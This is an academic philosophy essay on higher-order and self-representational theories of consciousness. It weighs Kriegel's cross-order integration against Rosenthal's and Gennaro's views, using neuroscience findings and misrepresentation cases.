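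Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh interfered with the return signals in people. A magnetic pulse over the brain's motion area makes many people see moving flashes. When a pulse over the primary visual cortex followed a few hundredths of a second later, the flashes lost their motion or disappeared. This is better evidence than a recording because the experimenters changed the brain's activity and the experience changed with it.

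Re-entry also fits Kriegel's idea of integration better than synchrony does in one respect, because it consists of influence in both directions. Two groups of neurons can synchronize without affecting each other if a third group drives both. Synchrony's advantage is that two groups could presumably fall out of step while each fired as much as before. M◊ and M\* would then outlast their integration, as the parts of a complex must be able to do. If re-entry stops, however, the activity at either end may die away.

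The brain may use both synchrony and re-entry, since signals travelling round a loop can produce synchrony. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* lists gamma activity, re-entrant processing and long-distance synchrony as separate candidate signatures of consciousness and reports no consensus about which is reliable. The evidence from the monkeys and the magnetic pulses does not require a higher-order representation. The loops that Lamme emphasizes can join one representation of the world to another, so his evidence supports re-entry but not Kriegel's use of it.

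### What should happen when the coupling fails

Kriegel and Rosenthal disagree about whether the woman consciously sees the tomato when nothing joins her perception to her thought about it. An experimenter could try to create this situation by disrupting only the coupling between her visual and prefrontal activity, leaving the activity itself unchanged. Her experience should then stop if Kriegel is right and continue if Rosenthal is. It should also continue on Lamme's theory, which requires only feedback within her visual cortex. The table assumes this feedback is intact throughout.

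| What her brain is doing | Kriegel | Rosenthal | Lamme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and higher-order thought, coupled | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Perception and higher-order thought, not coupled | Unconscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Perception without a higher-order thought | Unconscious | Unconscious | Conscious |

To test the second row, an experimenter would have to do four things:

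1. Show that visual activity still represents the tomato during the disruption.
2. Show that prefrontal activity still represents the woman's seeing.
3. Disrupt the coupling without much changing the activity at either end, perhaps by applying weak alternating currents to the two regions out of step.
4. Find out whether she consciously sees the tomato.

The last step is especially hard. If the woman still has the thought "I am seeing something red", it will presumably lead her to say so. Rosenthal would believe her, but Kriegel would have to say that she is sincere but mistaken. If she says she sees nothing, Rosenthal can reply that she had lost the thought after all, or that she could no longer put it into words. The result would count heavily against Rosenthal only if there were independent evidence that she still had the thought while she denied seeing anything.

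Existing experiments come close to parts of this test. Pascual-Leone and Walsh interfered with a connection, but it was within the visual system. Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues, whom Kriegel cites, applied magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and reported that people became worse at judging how clearly they had seen a shape, though they could still identify it. That region may contain M\*, so the pulses may have changed M\* itself. Neither experiment removed the coupling while keeping both representations in place, so neither tests the prediction on which Kriegel and Rosenthal disagree.

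Even a successful test would leave open whether the coupling *is* the integration or is only something the integration requires. Kriegel's chapter distinguishes brain activity that causes consciousness from brain activity that constitutes it, and suggests that timing might separate them, since a match lights slightly after someone strikes it, whereas water is present at the same moment as H₂O. He then argues that the two hypotheses about consciousness may still fit all the same evidence, though he is not entirely persuaded of this. His own theory requires that the brain activity constitute consciousness, since he says that the integrated state is the conscious state.

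### The adversarial test of 2025

The Cogitate Consortium measured coupling between visual and prefrontal areas on a large scale, although its aim was to test other theories (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Supporters of global workspace theory and of integrated information theory, which grew out of Tononi's work on Φ, agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what would count against each theory. The neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

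The 256 participants looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and participants pressed a button when they saw one of a few targets. The researchers measured blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 102 others. The remaining 34 were patients with electrodes inside the skull, which gave the most precise recordings.

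A computer program using the electrode recordings could classify whether a patient was looking at a face or an object with over 95 per cent accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent from the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The prefrontal information lasted only from about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. The program could also identify which way a face was turned with about 95 per cent accuracy from the back of the brain, but could not identify this at all from the prefrontal recordings.

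Global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but in the main analysis none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the brain, but the researchers did not find it.

The interesting result for Kriegel is the "content-specific synchronization between frontal and early visual areas" reported in the abstract, but the details favour him less than this phrase suggests. The researchers measured how areas specialized for faces or objects were coupled to the prefrontal cortex and, separately, to early visual areas. They did not directly measure coupling between the frontal and early visual areas. Their planned measure, pairwise phase consistency, supported neither theory. It showed some synchrony, but at low frequencies, and mostly because the picture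 had triggered responses in both places.

The positive result came from an exploratory measure, which tracks whether the *strength* of activity rises and falls together in two areas. By this measure, the patients' prefrontal cortex was coupled to both face areas and object areas in the gamma range, at about the time workspace theory predicted. Blood-flow scans also showed coupling between the face area and part of the prefrontal cortex, but nothing similar for objects. This is some evidence of interaction, though not of the phase synchrony that was supposed to bind M\* to M◊.

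Kriegel's hypothesis is compatible with these findings, since visual and prefrontal areas seem to interact while people consciously see things. But nobody identified a higher-order representation. If a program can detect a face from prefrontal activity, that activity carries information about a face. The thought "I am seeing a face" would carry that information, but so would a plain representation of a face, which the brain might use to guide a decision. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the same coupling occurs in unconscious perception. The coupling that did not depend on the task involved the inferior frontal gyrus, which is not among the three regions Kriegel considered.

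Timing is a further difficulty. A picture that stays on the screen for 1.5 seconds presumably looks continuously present, but the magnetic recordings showed only brief coupling between the face areas and the prefrontal cortex. Workspace theorists can say that the brain stores the content silently between updates. But for Kriegel, the conscious state exists only while its parts are integrated, so if this coupling were the integration, the experience should end when the coupling does. He could reply that the instruments missed a weaker, longer-lasting coupling, or that integration takes some other form.

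### Does the prefrontal cortex have to take part?

The Cogitate Consortium did not find information about which way a face was turned in the prefrontal cortex, and this has added to an older dispute. People consciously see which way a face is turned, so one would expect to find that information there if the prefrontal cortex supplied the content of their experience. The consortium therefore takes its results to challenge higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies visual content, but not those in which it only makes people conscious of content held at the back of the brain.

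Kriegel has held both views. In his 2007 hypothesis, the floor-level representation determines what an experience is of, so M\* could leave out which way a face is turned. By 2009 he held that the higher-order content determines what the experience is like. M\* should then include the direction, because a face turned left looks different from one turned right. If M\* is in the prefrontal cortex, the results therefore favour his earlier view, unless the prefrontal cortex encodes direction too finely for the electrodes to detect.

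*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the test's more important lesson is about the measurements rather than the theories, but it does not dismiss every negative result as a detection failure. The prefrontal sites that showed no burst of activity when a picture vanished had responded strongly when it appeared, so insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing second burst. The failure to detect whether a face pointed left or right is easier to doubt, because that requires finer information than detecting a burst of activity.

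Closer To Truth notes that Kriegel's theory, like other higher-order theories, is challenged by evidence that people with prefrontal damage keep much of their conscious experience. A defender can reply that the damage usually spares some prefrontal tissue, which may be enough to support that experience. Kriegel's seven hypotheses make this reply easier, because if consciousness survives the loss of one region, that refutes only the hypotheses that require that region. But each further patient who sees normally after losing more of the prefrontal cortex makes the reply less plausible.

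Experiments on animals could interfere with connections more precisely. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice. These animals have a drawback for Kriegel's purposes, because they can't say what they see and it is uncertain whether a mouse represents its own seeing.

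Cross-order integration doesn't require a prefrontal M\*. As the Cogitate Consortium points out, theorists can respond to awkward data by relocating a process in the brain while keeping the core of the theory. Kriegel could place M\* at the back of the brain, next to the perceptions it represents. He would then need another way to recognize it, because prefrontal activity would no longer be even weak evidence that a person is representing her own seeing.

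## Whether representing a part is enough to represent the whole

Integration may join M◊ and M\* into one state, but it doesn't make that state represent itself. When the woman in the kitchen sees the tomato, M\* still represents only M◊. Nothing represents M\* or the whole state, M. Similarly, if one member of a string quartet writes a biography of another, the biography isn't about the quartet as a whole.

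Kriegel proposes that M\* represents M *by* representing M◊. A painting can represent a cabinet by representing its front door, and he thinks that a perception can do the same. M\* would then represent M◊ directly and M indirectly. In 2007 he said that this would be a promising addition to the integration theory if someone could solve four problems:

1. It is unclear what distinguishes direct from indirect representation.
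2. Cabinets are objects, and it is unclear how anything could represent a state or an event indirectly. Kriegel credits this problem to Dan Zahavi.
3. Some fact has to settle whether a representation of a part also represents the whole.
4. What a person represents only indirectly may not be present in her experience. This problem comes from Paul Raymont.

The problem about events seems the easiest. A photograph of a bride signing the register, which is one event within a wedding, is also a photograph of the wedding. If M◊ and M\* are events in the brain, a representation of M◊ could perhaps represent M in the same way.

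### The principle of indirect representation

In a footnote, Kriegel answers the third problem by requiring the whole to be a complex, which can cease to exist while its parts survive. A cabinet works only if its door and frame are connected in a certain way, so a picture of the door can also be a picture of the cabinet. If the cabinet were a mere sum of its door and frame, a picture of the door would not also be a picture of the cabinet. He adds that being a complex may be necessary but not sufficient.

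A later critic attributes a bolder claim to him. According to Phillips (2014), in *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness*, Kriegel relies on this principle:

*If X represents Y, and Y is a highly integrated part of a complex object Z, then X also represents Z, indirectly.*

Here integration is both necessary and sufficient for a state that represents a part to represent the whole. Kriegel supports this principle with cases he finds intuitive, such as perceiving an apple by perceiving its front surface.

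| Case | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | The painting | The door | The cabinet |
| Seeing an apple | The perception | The front surface | The apple |
| Consciously seeing a tomato | M\* | M◊ | M |

The painting example supports Kriegel less than the apple example does. Levine reports that Kriegel's 2009 thesis requires a conscious state to represent itself "non-derivatively", the way minds represent things and words on a screen don't. A painting of a cabinet door represents the cabinet partly because people interpret it that way. Nobody interprets M\* like this, so Kriegel needs the apple example, which comes from perception.

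The principle also implies too much. M◊ is a highly integrated part of the woman's brain, whether or not anything joins it to M\*. So if M\* represents M◊, it indirectly represents her brain, which includes M\*. The separate thought that Rosenthal posits would therefore represent something it is part of, even without cross-order integration.

Kriegel could restrict the principle to things more tightly integrated than a brain, but a living brain seems at least as integrated as a cabinet. Or he could say that M\* represents only the smallest complex that contains M◊. But the smallest complex that contains the door may be the door with its hinges, and then the painting wouldn't show the cabinet.

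### Does the awareness represent itself?

Suppose Kriegel can repair the principle, so that M\* represents M. M\* is part of M, but it doesn't follow that M\* represents itself, because a state can represent a whole without representing each of its parts. For example, someone can think about Paris without thinking about each of its drains.

According to Levine, Kriegel holds that vision indirectly represents an entire object, including the parts hidden from view. If the perception of an apple's front represents its back, then M\* presumably represents both parts of M by representing M◊. M◊ is like the apple's front and M\* is like its back, so M\* would indirectly represent itself.

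This seems to bring back the causal obstacle, since neither M\* nor M can cause M\*. Kriegel answers that only direct representation requires causation. M◊ causes M\*, so M\* represents M◊ directly, and its indirect representation of M depends on how M◊ and M\* are joined. He must therefore weaken the first premise of the causal argument to say that a mental state represents something *directly* only if it stands in a suitable causal relation to it. This is reasonable, because if vision represents the back of the apple at all, it does so without that sort of causal link, since the back sends no light to the viewer's eyes.

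But the apple existed before anyone saw it, and it caused the perception through its front. M comes into existence only after M◊ has caused M\*. This is more like the case of an artist who paints a loose door in a workshop, and a carpenter who builds the door into a cabinet a week later. According to the principle, the painting began to represent the cabinet when the carpenter finished. It seems more natural to say that the painting still shows only a door, which is now part of a cabinet.

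Kriegel could reply that M\* resembles live video more than a painting. A camera pointed at the door throughout the work would show a cabinet by the end. This is a good reply if M◊ continues to sustain M\* after integration, as the door continues to affect the camera. The principle doesn't include this requirement, so Kriegel would have to add it.

The 2009 thesis also requires a conscious state to represent itself "essentially", as a person represents herself when she uses the word "I". M must represent itself as *this very state*, not just as something that happens to be itself. Indirect representation doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the woman walks past a shop and sees an elbow reflected in the window. By seeing the elbow she sees a person, and she thinks that this person ought to mend her sleeve, but she doesn't realize that the person is herself. Likewise, M\* could represent a whole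 that includes M\* without representing it as the very state to which M\* belongs.

Even if M\* represents M, it does not follow that M represents itself. A library does not represent itself just because one of its books is about the library. Kriegel may think that an integrated state represents whatever its parts represent, as a newspaper reports whatever its articles report. That is plausible for some wholes, but he would need a reason to think M is more like the newspaper than the library.

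### A cabinet or a panel?

Phillips offers counterexamples to the principle. He also argues that when people seem to represent a whole by representing a part, we can explain the case without indirect representation. He considers his explanation better than Kriegel's in several ways and concludes that Kriegel's theory of consciousness is implausible.

We can test the principle with two cases that involve the same part and whole. Two visitors look at a kitchen cabinet whose plain door sits flush with the wall. One looks for a handle and asks whether the cups are inside. The other takes the door for a wooden panel and asks whether she may hang a picture on it. Both perceptions represent the door, which is equally well integrated into the cabinet in both cases, so the principle implies that both represent the cabinet. Yet only the visitor who asked about the cups seems to represent a cabinet.

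Both visitors represent the door, but only one visitor's mind treats it as part of something larger, which leads her to expect shelves behind it. Whether a perceiver represents the whole therefore depends on how she uses her representation of the part, not on how firmly the part is attached to the whole.

Integration doesn't seem necessary either. A visitor to a film set may see a plywood house front and expect rooms behind it. If she walks round the back and finds only scaffolding, she learns that she was mistaken. So she must already have represented a house, although the front was never part of one.

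Levine suggests that in cases like these, when he sees the front of a house, he may represent the whole house in *thought* on the basis of what he sees. There would then be two representations, one of the front and one of the house, instead of a single one with both a direct and an indirect content. On this explanation, the visitor who wants to hang a picture lacks the thought about a cabinet, and the visitor to the film set has a false thought about a house.

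Levine's explanation may not cover every case. People see a cat behind a picket fence as one cat, not as strips of fur, and they don't seem to need a separate thought to do so. But this example doesn't help Kriegel much. If the visual system fills in the hidden parts, it represents the whole cat because of what it adds, not because the visible strips in fact belong to a cat.

Kriegel's 2012 reply to his critics predates Phillips's paper, but he could answer the panel case by saying that both visitors see the cabinet and one of them doesn't recognize it. This is somewhat plausible, since we might well say, "She looked straight at the cabinet and thought it was a panel."

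Phillips's later work casts doubt on how much we can infer from such ways of talking. In *Seeing and Perceptual Content* (2016), he argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether vision represents ordinary objects in addition to low-level features. He also holds that whether someone counts as seeing an object depends on the context. If he is right, we can say in some contexts that the visitor saw the cabinet, or that someone saw an apple, without settling what their visual system represented.

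Even if Kriegel is right that both visitors see the cabinet, one of them doesn't know there is a cabinet in the room. If the woman in the kitchen is aware of her conscious state M only in this sense, she is aware of M◊, which happens to be part of M. But Kriegel wanted her awareness of M to be part of what the experience is like for her.

The woman's case would be like that of the visitor who asked about the cups only if her mind treated M◊ as part of a larger state that includes her awareness of it. Perhaps it does if she expects to be able to say what she is seeing and would be surprised if she couldn't. But joining M◊ to M\* doesn't guarantee that she has this expectation, just as screwing a door to a frame doesn't guarantee that visitors will see the door as part of a cabinet. And if self-representation depends on such expectations, it depends on functional role. Levine has already argued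 that Kriegel would lose his case against simpler theories if he appealed to functional role.

Kriegel also can't use the explanation Levine gives for houses. If the woman represents M in a separate thought, that thought lies outside M, so M still doesn't represent itself. Kriegel could enlarge the conscious state to include the new thought, but he would then need another thought to represent the enlarged state.

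### What is present in experience

Kriegel wants M\* to represent the whole state because he thinks the woman's awareness of her seeing is itself present in her experience. On his theory, something is present in an experience only if the experience represents it. So M\* has to be represented too, and he uses indirect representation to include it. This makes Raymont's problem especially serious, because if indirect content is not present in experience, the proposal fails even if M\* does indirectly represent M. Levine says the issue "strikes at the heart of his theory", though Kriegel treats it as relatively unimportant.

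Levine asks whether the whole house is present in his experience when he sees only the front. It might be, in a weak sense. The woman experiences the tomato as a solid object with a back, so the back is not absent from her experience in the way the contents of the next room are. But if the back is bruised, the bruise is not part of her experience. If M\* is like the back of the tomato, she might experience her seeing as having a further side, without that side being present to her.

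Kriegel needs more than this, because he likens a person's awareness of her own perceiving to her dim awareness of things at the edge of her vision. She sees those things without attending to them, but she doesn't see the back of an apple or a house even dimly. If her awareness of her own perceiving is like her awareness of those hidden parts, it is less present in her experience than the comparison with peripheral vision implies.

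In discussing another objection, Kriegel claims that any content of a conscious state is conscious. He makes this claim to block a regress. The higher-order content of M, he argues, doesn't need a further content about it to be conscious, because M is already conscious.

Levine accepts that Kriegel may use the word "conscious" in this way, but denies that doing so puts the awareness into the woman's experience. He thinks that both this move and the appeal to indirect representation give her awareness only "by proxy". The tomato example supports his view. If seeing the front of the tomato indirectly represents the entire tomato, including its hidden parts, then the seeds are part of the content of her conscious state. That content is conscious by Kriegel's standard, but the seeds are not present in her experience until she cuts the tomato open.

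### Settling for the part

A part-whole theorist could give up the claim about the whole and say that M\* represents only M◊. She would no longer need the principle of indirect representation, and causal accounts of representation would apply to M\* without amendment. She could still hold that M exists only while something integrates its parts. But no state would represent itself, and the woman would be aware only of M◊.

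If nothing represents M\*, it would also be hard to explain how a subject's awareness could be present in her experience. Giustina, in *An Acquaintance Alternative to Self-Representationalism*, explains why many philosophers want it to be. When she fills her mouth with ripe strawberries, the experience is like something, and it is like that *for her*. She regards its being for her as part of what the experience is like, just as the taste is. HOT theory explains this aspect by an unconscious representation, and she objects that such a representation is not present in experience. The same objection applies to an unrepresented M\*.

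The theorist could reply that M\*, unlike Rosenthal's separate thought, is part of the conscious state. This reply helps only if the parts of a conscious state are automatically present in experience. If M is a brain state, its parts include the activity of single neurons, which nobody experiences as such.

Gennaro would lose little by letting M\* represent only M◊, because he doesn't find any awareness of his own perceiving in ordinary experience. Kriegel would lose much more, because he would have to give up his main argument against HOT theory, though his theory and HOT theory would still disagree about cases in which nothing integrates the parts.

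Giustina accepts that experience includes this awareness but denies that it is a representation. On her account, people are *acquainted* with their conscious states, meaning that they stand in a direct mental relation to them. Levine has also come to think that no reductive theory can explain this awareness in terms of representation. Kriegel's side objects that acquaintance is unfamiliar and unlike anything else, whereas representation is familiar. Giustina answers that the special kind of representation Kriegel needs is no more familiar than acquaintance. Kriegel used the examples of apples and cabinets to make indirect representation familiar, but they don't clearly involve it, which supports her answer.

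## What happens when the two parts disagree

If M\* represents M◊, it can presumably misrepresent M◊. The philosopher Karen Neander made this a standard problem for HOT theory in 1998 with a case of three people, which Woolley (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of the Higher Order Thought Theory of Consciousness*, adapts. All three have the thought "I am seeing green", and all three say that they see a green patch. Call them Ann, Ben and Cara:

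- **Ann** has a perception of green, so her thought is accurate.
- **Ben** has a perception of red. This is a mismatch, because his thought attributes a content that his perception lacks.
- **Cara** has no visual perception at all. Her higher-order thought is targetless, since the first-order state it is about does not exist.

On any causal account of representation, it seems possible for a thought about a perception to occur without that perception. The perception normally causes the thought, but an effect can occur without its usual cause, just as a short circuit can ring a doorbell when nobody is at the door.

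Neander asked which state does the "phenomenal labor", meaning which one determines what an experience is like. Suppose Ben's perception represents red, but his thought represents it as a perception of green. If he experiences red, the thought contributes nothing to what his experience is like, and it is unclear why consciousness should require it. If he experiences green, the perception contributes nothing, though one would expect the colours in experience to come from perception.

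### Putting the thought inside the state

Part-whole theorists can seem to have an advantage here. Cara has no M◊, so if M◊ is a part of M, she is not in M.

But Ben has both parts, and making them parts of one thing doesn't make them agree. If someone labels a jar of salt "sugar", gluing the label on more firmly won't turn the salt into sugar. Weisberg's *Same old, same old* (2008) discusses the objection that HOT theory divides the phenomenal labour illicitly and so loses the intimacy between a conscious state and our awareness of it. Kidd's *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation* (2009) reports Weisberg's conclusion that theories of self-representation are in no better position to explain consciousness.

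Literal self-representation wouldn't solve the problem either. The sentence "This sentence has nine words" is about itself but is false. If a state represented itself, its target would always exist, which rules out cases like Cara's, but the state could still misrepresent that target. Integrating the parts would help only if the process that joins them also checks whether they match.

The three main theories therefore need a verdict on Ben as well as on Cara.

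| | Ann (perceives green) | Ben (perceives red) | Cara (perceives nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal | Experience of green | Experience of green | Experience of green |
| Kriegel (2009) | Experience of green | Experience of green | No conscious state |
| Gennaro | Experience of green | No conscious state of that kind | No conscious state of that kind |

### Rosenthal and the state that does not exist

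Rosenthal holds that what an experience is like for a person depends on how she is aware of herself. Ann, Ben and Cara are aware of themselves in the same way, so on his view their experiences are subjectively indistinguishable. According to Woolley, Rosenthal regards cases like Ben's and Cara's as rare but natural, and thinks it an advantage of HOT theory that it can explain why these people report what they do.

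Ned Block objected in 2011 that targetless thoughts make the theory incoherent. HOT theory, he argued, treats a suitable higher-order thought as sufficient for a conscious state, but also treats being the object of such a thought as necessary. Cara has the thought, so she should be in a conscious state. But the only relevant state she has is the thought itself, and she has no thought about that. Weisberg (2010), in *Misrepresenting consciousness*, sets out an argument of this kind in nine steps, which we can shorten to six:

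1. There is something it is like for Cara, so she is in a conscious state.
2. That state is either her perception of green or her thought about it.
3. Her perception of green does not exist.
4. She is not aware of her thought.
5. Nobody can be in a conscious state that does not exist.
6. So Cara is in a conscious state that she is not aware of being in.

The conclusion contradicts the transitivity principle. Rosenthal and Weisberg avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 5. They hold that being in a conscious state is just being aware of oneself *as* being in it, and that people can be aware of themselves as something they are not. For example, a man can be aware of himself as handsome when he isn't. They also use Gilbert Harman's example of Macbeth, who is in some sense aware of a dagger although there is none.

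Rosenthal answers that a mental state can be conscious even if it doesn't exist. A dagger that doesn't exist can't be sharp, but a child can fear a monster that doesn't exist. Rosenthal's answer works only if being conscious is like being feared rather than like being sharp. The transitivity principle suggests that it is like being feared, since it characterizes conscious states by their subject's awareness of them. So Block's charge of incoherence seems to fail against this version of HOT theory.

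A more serious worry is about what the theory explains. Alex Byrne pointed out in 1997 that if Cara has an experience, a single higher-order thought is enough to produce one. HOT theory was supposed to explain consciousness using two unconscious states, one representing the other. If one unconscious thought can produce an experience alone, we may wonder why one unconscious perception can't. Weisberg replies that the objection relies on the assumption that consciousness is an intrinsic quality of a state. For a HOT theorist, consciousness is how a person's mental life appears to her, and a thought about her mental life can explain that. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain what happens to the perception itself when it becomes conscious.

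Weisberg and Rosenthal also point out that Cara's thought is never entirely empty, because it is about Cara, who exists. She will also have other mental states, and the thought might be misdescribing one of them. If she is listening to the radio, for example, it might misdescribe her hearing as a perception of green. But it is hard to see why the thought would be about her hearing rather than an itch in her foot. In his earlier paper, Weisberg doubted that keeping some first-order state as the target achieves much beyond avoiding "an awkward way of speaking".

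Richard Brown gives up a different assumption by holding that there is something it is like to be in the higher-order state itself, even though the subject is not aware of being in it. Cara's case then poses no problem, because her higher-order state exists. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that, on this view, there is never anything it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain.

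### Kriegel and the missing part

Kriegel agrees with Rosenthal about Ben. In his 2009 book, he distinguishes a perception's actual content, which he calls its "schmalitative" character, from the content M\* attributes to it, which is the qualitative character of the experience. In Levine's example, a person's visual system attributes one colour property to a tomato while she represents herself as attributing another, and her experience has the second quality. On Kriegel's 2007 view, M◊ determined the qualitative character, so Ben would presumably have an experience of red.

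Kriegel disagrees with Rosenthal about Cara because her M\* has nothing to be integrated with. Levine sees no basis in Kriegel's theory for thinking that what it is like for Cara would differ from what it is like for Ben, if M\* settles the quality of Ben's experience and Cara's M\* has the same content. Weisberg and Rosenthal similarly argue that Cara's state makes her aware of herself as seeing green, whether or not we call it conscious, and they note that Kriegel accepts the transitivity principle.

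Kriegel could reply that M\* settles *which* experience a person has, while integration settles whether she has one. Similarly, a slide determines which picture a projector shows, but no picture appears until the lamp is on. On this view, Ben has an experience because he has both M\* and integration, whereas Cara has only M\* and so has no experience.

This answers Levine, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose Ben's perception of red gradually fades and then disappears, while his thought that he is seeing green stays the same. According to Kriegel, he has an experience of green until the perception disappears, and then he has no experience. Yet he has lost only a perception of red. Kriegel needs to explain why Ben's experience of green depends on a perception that contributes nothing to its colour.

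### Gennaro and the guarantee of accuracy

Gennaro avoids this consequence by denying that Ben's perception and thought form a conscious state. In a 2006 chapter that Kidd quotes, Gennaro allows that someone who introspects may mistake jealousy for anger, but he denies that M\* can be similarly wrong about M◊ when a person is simply perceiving the world.

Pereplyotchik objects that Gennaro assumes this accuracy without arguing for it, and that the assumption is implausible. He thinks the ability to allow for errors is a strength of Rosenthal's theory. One of his examples is dental fear, in which a patient whose teeth are completely numb reports pain. HOT theorists say the patient's fear and the noise of the drill lead him to mistake the pressure of the dentist's hand for pain.

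Gennaro could reply that his theory allows introspective errors, and that the patient is introspecting. He could also question whether there is any error. Pain doesn't require damage to a tooth, so fear might cause a real first-order pain, which the patient then represents accurately. The patient's numb teeth don't rule this out, because the pain might begin in his brain.

Gennaro can also give a reason to expect accuracy. Perhaps M\* can form only when it receives suitable feedback from M◊. Cara's thought would then never occur, and neither would Ben's, since his perception would send the wrong signals. Weisberg and Rosenthal consider this reply, citing Gennaro's 2012 book, and note that it need not rule out small errors. Someone with a perception of green might be aware of it as a perception of turquoise, but not of red.

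They object that even if Ben is impossible, we can still ask which of Ann's two states settles what her experience is like, just as we can ask which of two station clocks the drivers follow when a wire keeps both showing the same time. Gennaro could answer that both states are needed. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, it makes no sense to ask which key opened it. This answer seems reasonable for Ann, but if anyone like Ben exists, Gennaro has to say that such a person sincerely reports an experience of green without having one.

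### Kidd's infallible pointer

Kidd agrees with Gennaro that M\* cannot be wrong about M◊, and tries to explain why. He begins with what he calls the traditional notion of phenomenal quality, on which someone has an experience with a blue quality if and only if she is aware of a blue quality. Ben's case violates this condition in both directions, since he has a red quality without being aware of it and is aware of a green quality he doesn't have.

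But Kidd also wants a naturalistic theory, and naturalistic accounts of representation allow for error. He therefore proposes that M\* is *contingently* infallible, meaning it could misrepresent M◊ in some possible world but cannot do so in ours. Descriptions can't guarantee this, because "my perception of green" could describe a perception Ben had yesterday, or none at all.

Instead, he compares M\* to the word "I". The philosophers David Kaplan and John Perry distinguish the rule for using such a word, which Kaplan calls its character, from the content it has on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is roughly that it refers to whoever is speaking. When Smith and Jones each say "I am blue", they follow the same rule but talk about different people, and neither can accidentally refer to the other. Kidd's rule for M\* is roughly:

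*M\* represents the phenomenal qualities of whatever M◊ occurs with it in a complex state.*

Ben's M◊ is a perception of red, so by this rule his M\* represents red and he has an experience of red. The case of Ben, as Neander described it, is therefore impossible. If Ben still says that he sees green, the mistake must lie outside the complex, perhaps in a later thought about his experience. Cara's M\* doesn't belong to a complex, so it has no content under the rule, and she has no experience. Kidd thus seems to have dealt with both cases.

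However, M\* may avoid error only because it conveys so little. A woman with her eyes shut can point to a tin of paint and truly say "It is this colour" without knowing which colour it is. Likewise, Ben's M\* might be guaranteed to refer to the red of his perception without making him aware of it *as* red. If Kidd adds the concept RED to M\* to supply this awareness, he has to explain why M\* couldn't contain GREEN instead. He wouldn't need to add a concept if M\* contained the perception itself, as quotational theories propose, but his rule requires only that M\* and the perception occur in one complex.

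"I am here now" is also a doubtful example of contingent infallibility. The man in the boot could have been at home, so what he says is only contingently true. But the same words would also have been true if he had said them at home. Similarly, Ben could have had a perception of green, but his M\* would then have represented green. Kidd's naturalism requires a case in which M\* is wrong, and we have not yet found one. He suggests that "I am here now" could be false in worlds where space and time are very different, but he doesn't describe a corresponding error in M\*.

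Even if the proposal works, it may not favour part-whole theories. *Same-Order Theories and the Failure of Phenomenal Intimacy*, a post on The Brains Blog, points out that a HOT theorist could adopt the same kind of content. A separate thought could represent its subject as being in a "red\*" state, where "red\*" works like "here" or "now". On Kidd's account, the complex determines which perception M\* represents, but a HOT theorist could say the thought represents whichever perception caused it.

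### When the awareness is less detailed

Ben's case is extreme. In a more ordinary case, the woman in the kitchen might perceive an exact shade of red but be aware of herself only as seeing something red. Her M\* leaves out the exact shade without misrepresenting her perception.

Gennaro can allow this because he requires only a partial match. But he still has to say whether her experience includes the exact shade. If it does, M◊ supplies that part of the experience without help from M\*. If it doesn't, M\* limits the experience much as Rosenthal describes. Van Gulick faces a similar question. According to Kidd, he claims that the structure of a global state rules out any "problematic mismatch" but doesn't explain which mismatches are problematic.

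Rosenthal and the later Kriegel hold that the experience is only as detailed as M\*. Since experience seems very detailed, M\* would then have to be detailed too. Peter Carruthers objects that this would pointlessly duplicate information already in the perception and might overload the mind. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a person can be aware of many things as a group, such as a dense grove at the edge of her vision, without making out the individual trees. They add that people overestimate how much they see at any moment. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, mention that the mind could also save effort by using relational concepts such as "bluer than" instead of a separate concept for each shade.

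In a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, people who briefly saw twelve letters had the impression of seeing all of them clearly, but could name only about four. Yet if a cue immediately after the letters vanished indicated which ones to name, they could name those. So they must have briefly stored information about all twelve.

Block takes experiments like this to show that people consciously experience more than they can report. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*, suggest instead that M\* represents a person as clearly seeing all twelve letters without representing which letters they are. The details might exist only in an unconscious memory. This is possible, since in a dream someone may seem to read a whole page that has no particular words on it. It is harder to imagine looking straight at a tomato and experiencing red but no particular shade of red.

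Weisberg argues that once we accept small mismatches, we can't rule out Cara. If M\* can be wrong about any one property of a state, he sees no principled reason why it couldn't be wrong about all of them. It may then be unclear whether M\* misrepresents a real state or represents one that doesn't exist. In his example, someone mistakes piles of laundry in a basement for pink elephants. We could say that this person misrepresents the laundry or represents elephants that aren't there.

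The first step of this argument needs more support. Any one player may miss a football match, but the match can't take place if they all miss it. Likewise, M\* might need to get *something* right to represent M◊ at all. Ben and Cara also clearly differ, however hard it is to describe their errors, because Ben has two states that could form a whole and Cara has only one.

### Are there people like Ben and Cara?

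HOT theory allows for people like Ben and Cara but doesn't predict that any exist. Weisberg and Rosenthal think even occasional cases would strongly support it, because probably no other theory can accommodate them. Lau and Brown offer three kinds of evidence.

The most dramatic case is a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, a condition in which people with otherwise intact minds vividly hallucinate faces, objects or geometrical patterns. They usually know the hallucinations aren't real and can describe them lucidly. Patients with the rare form have damage to the primary visual cortex. If first-order visual states depend on feedback to that area, as Lamme holds and Block has been inclined to believe, these patients seem to have visual experiences without the first-order states.

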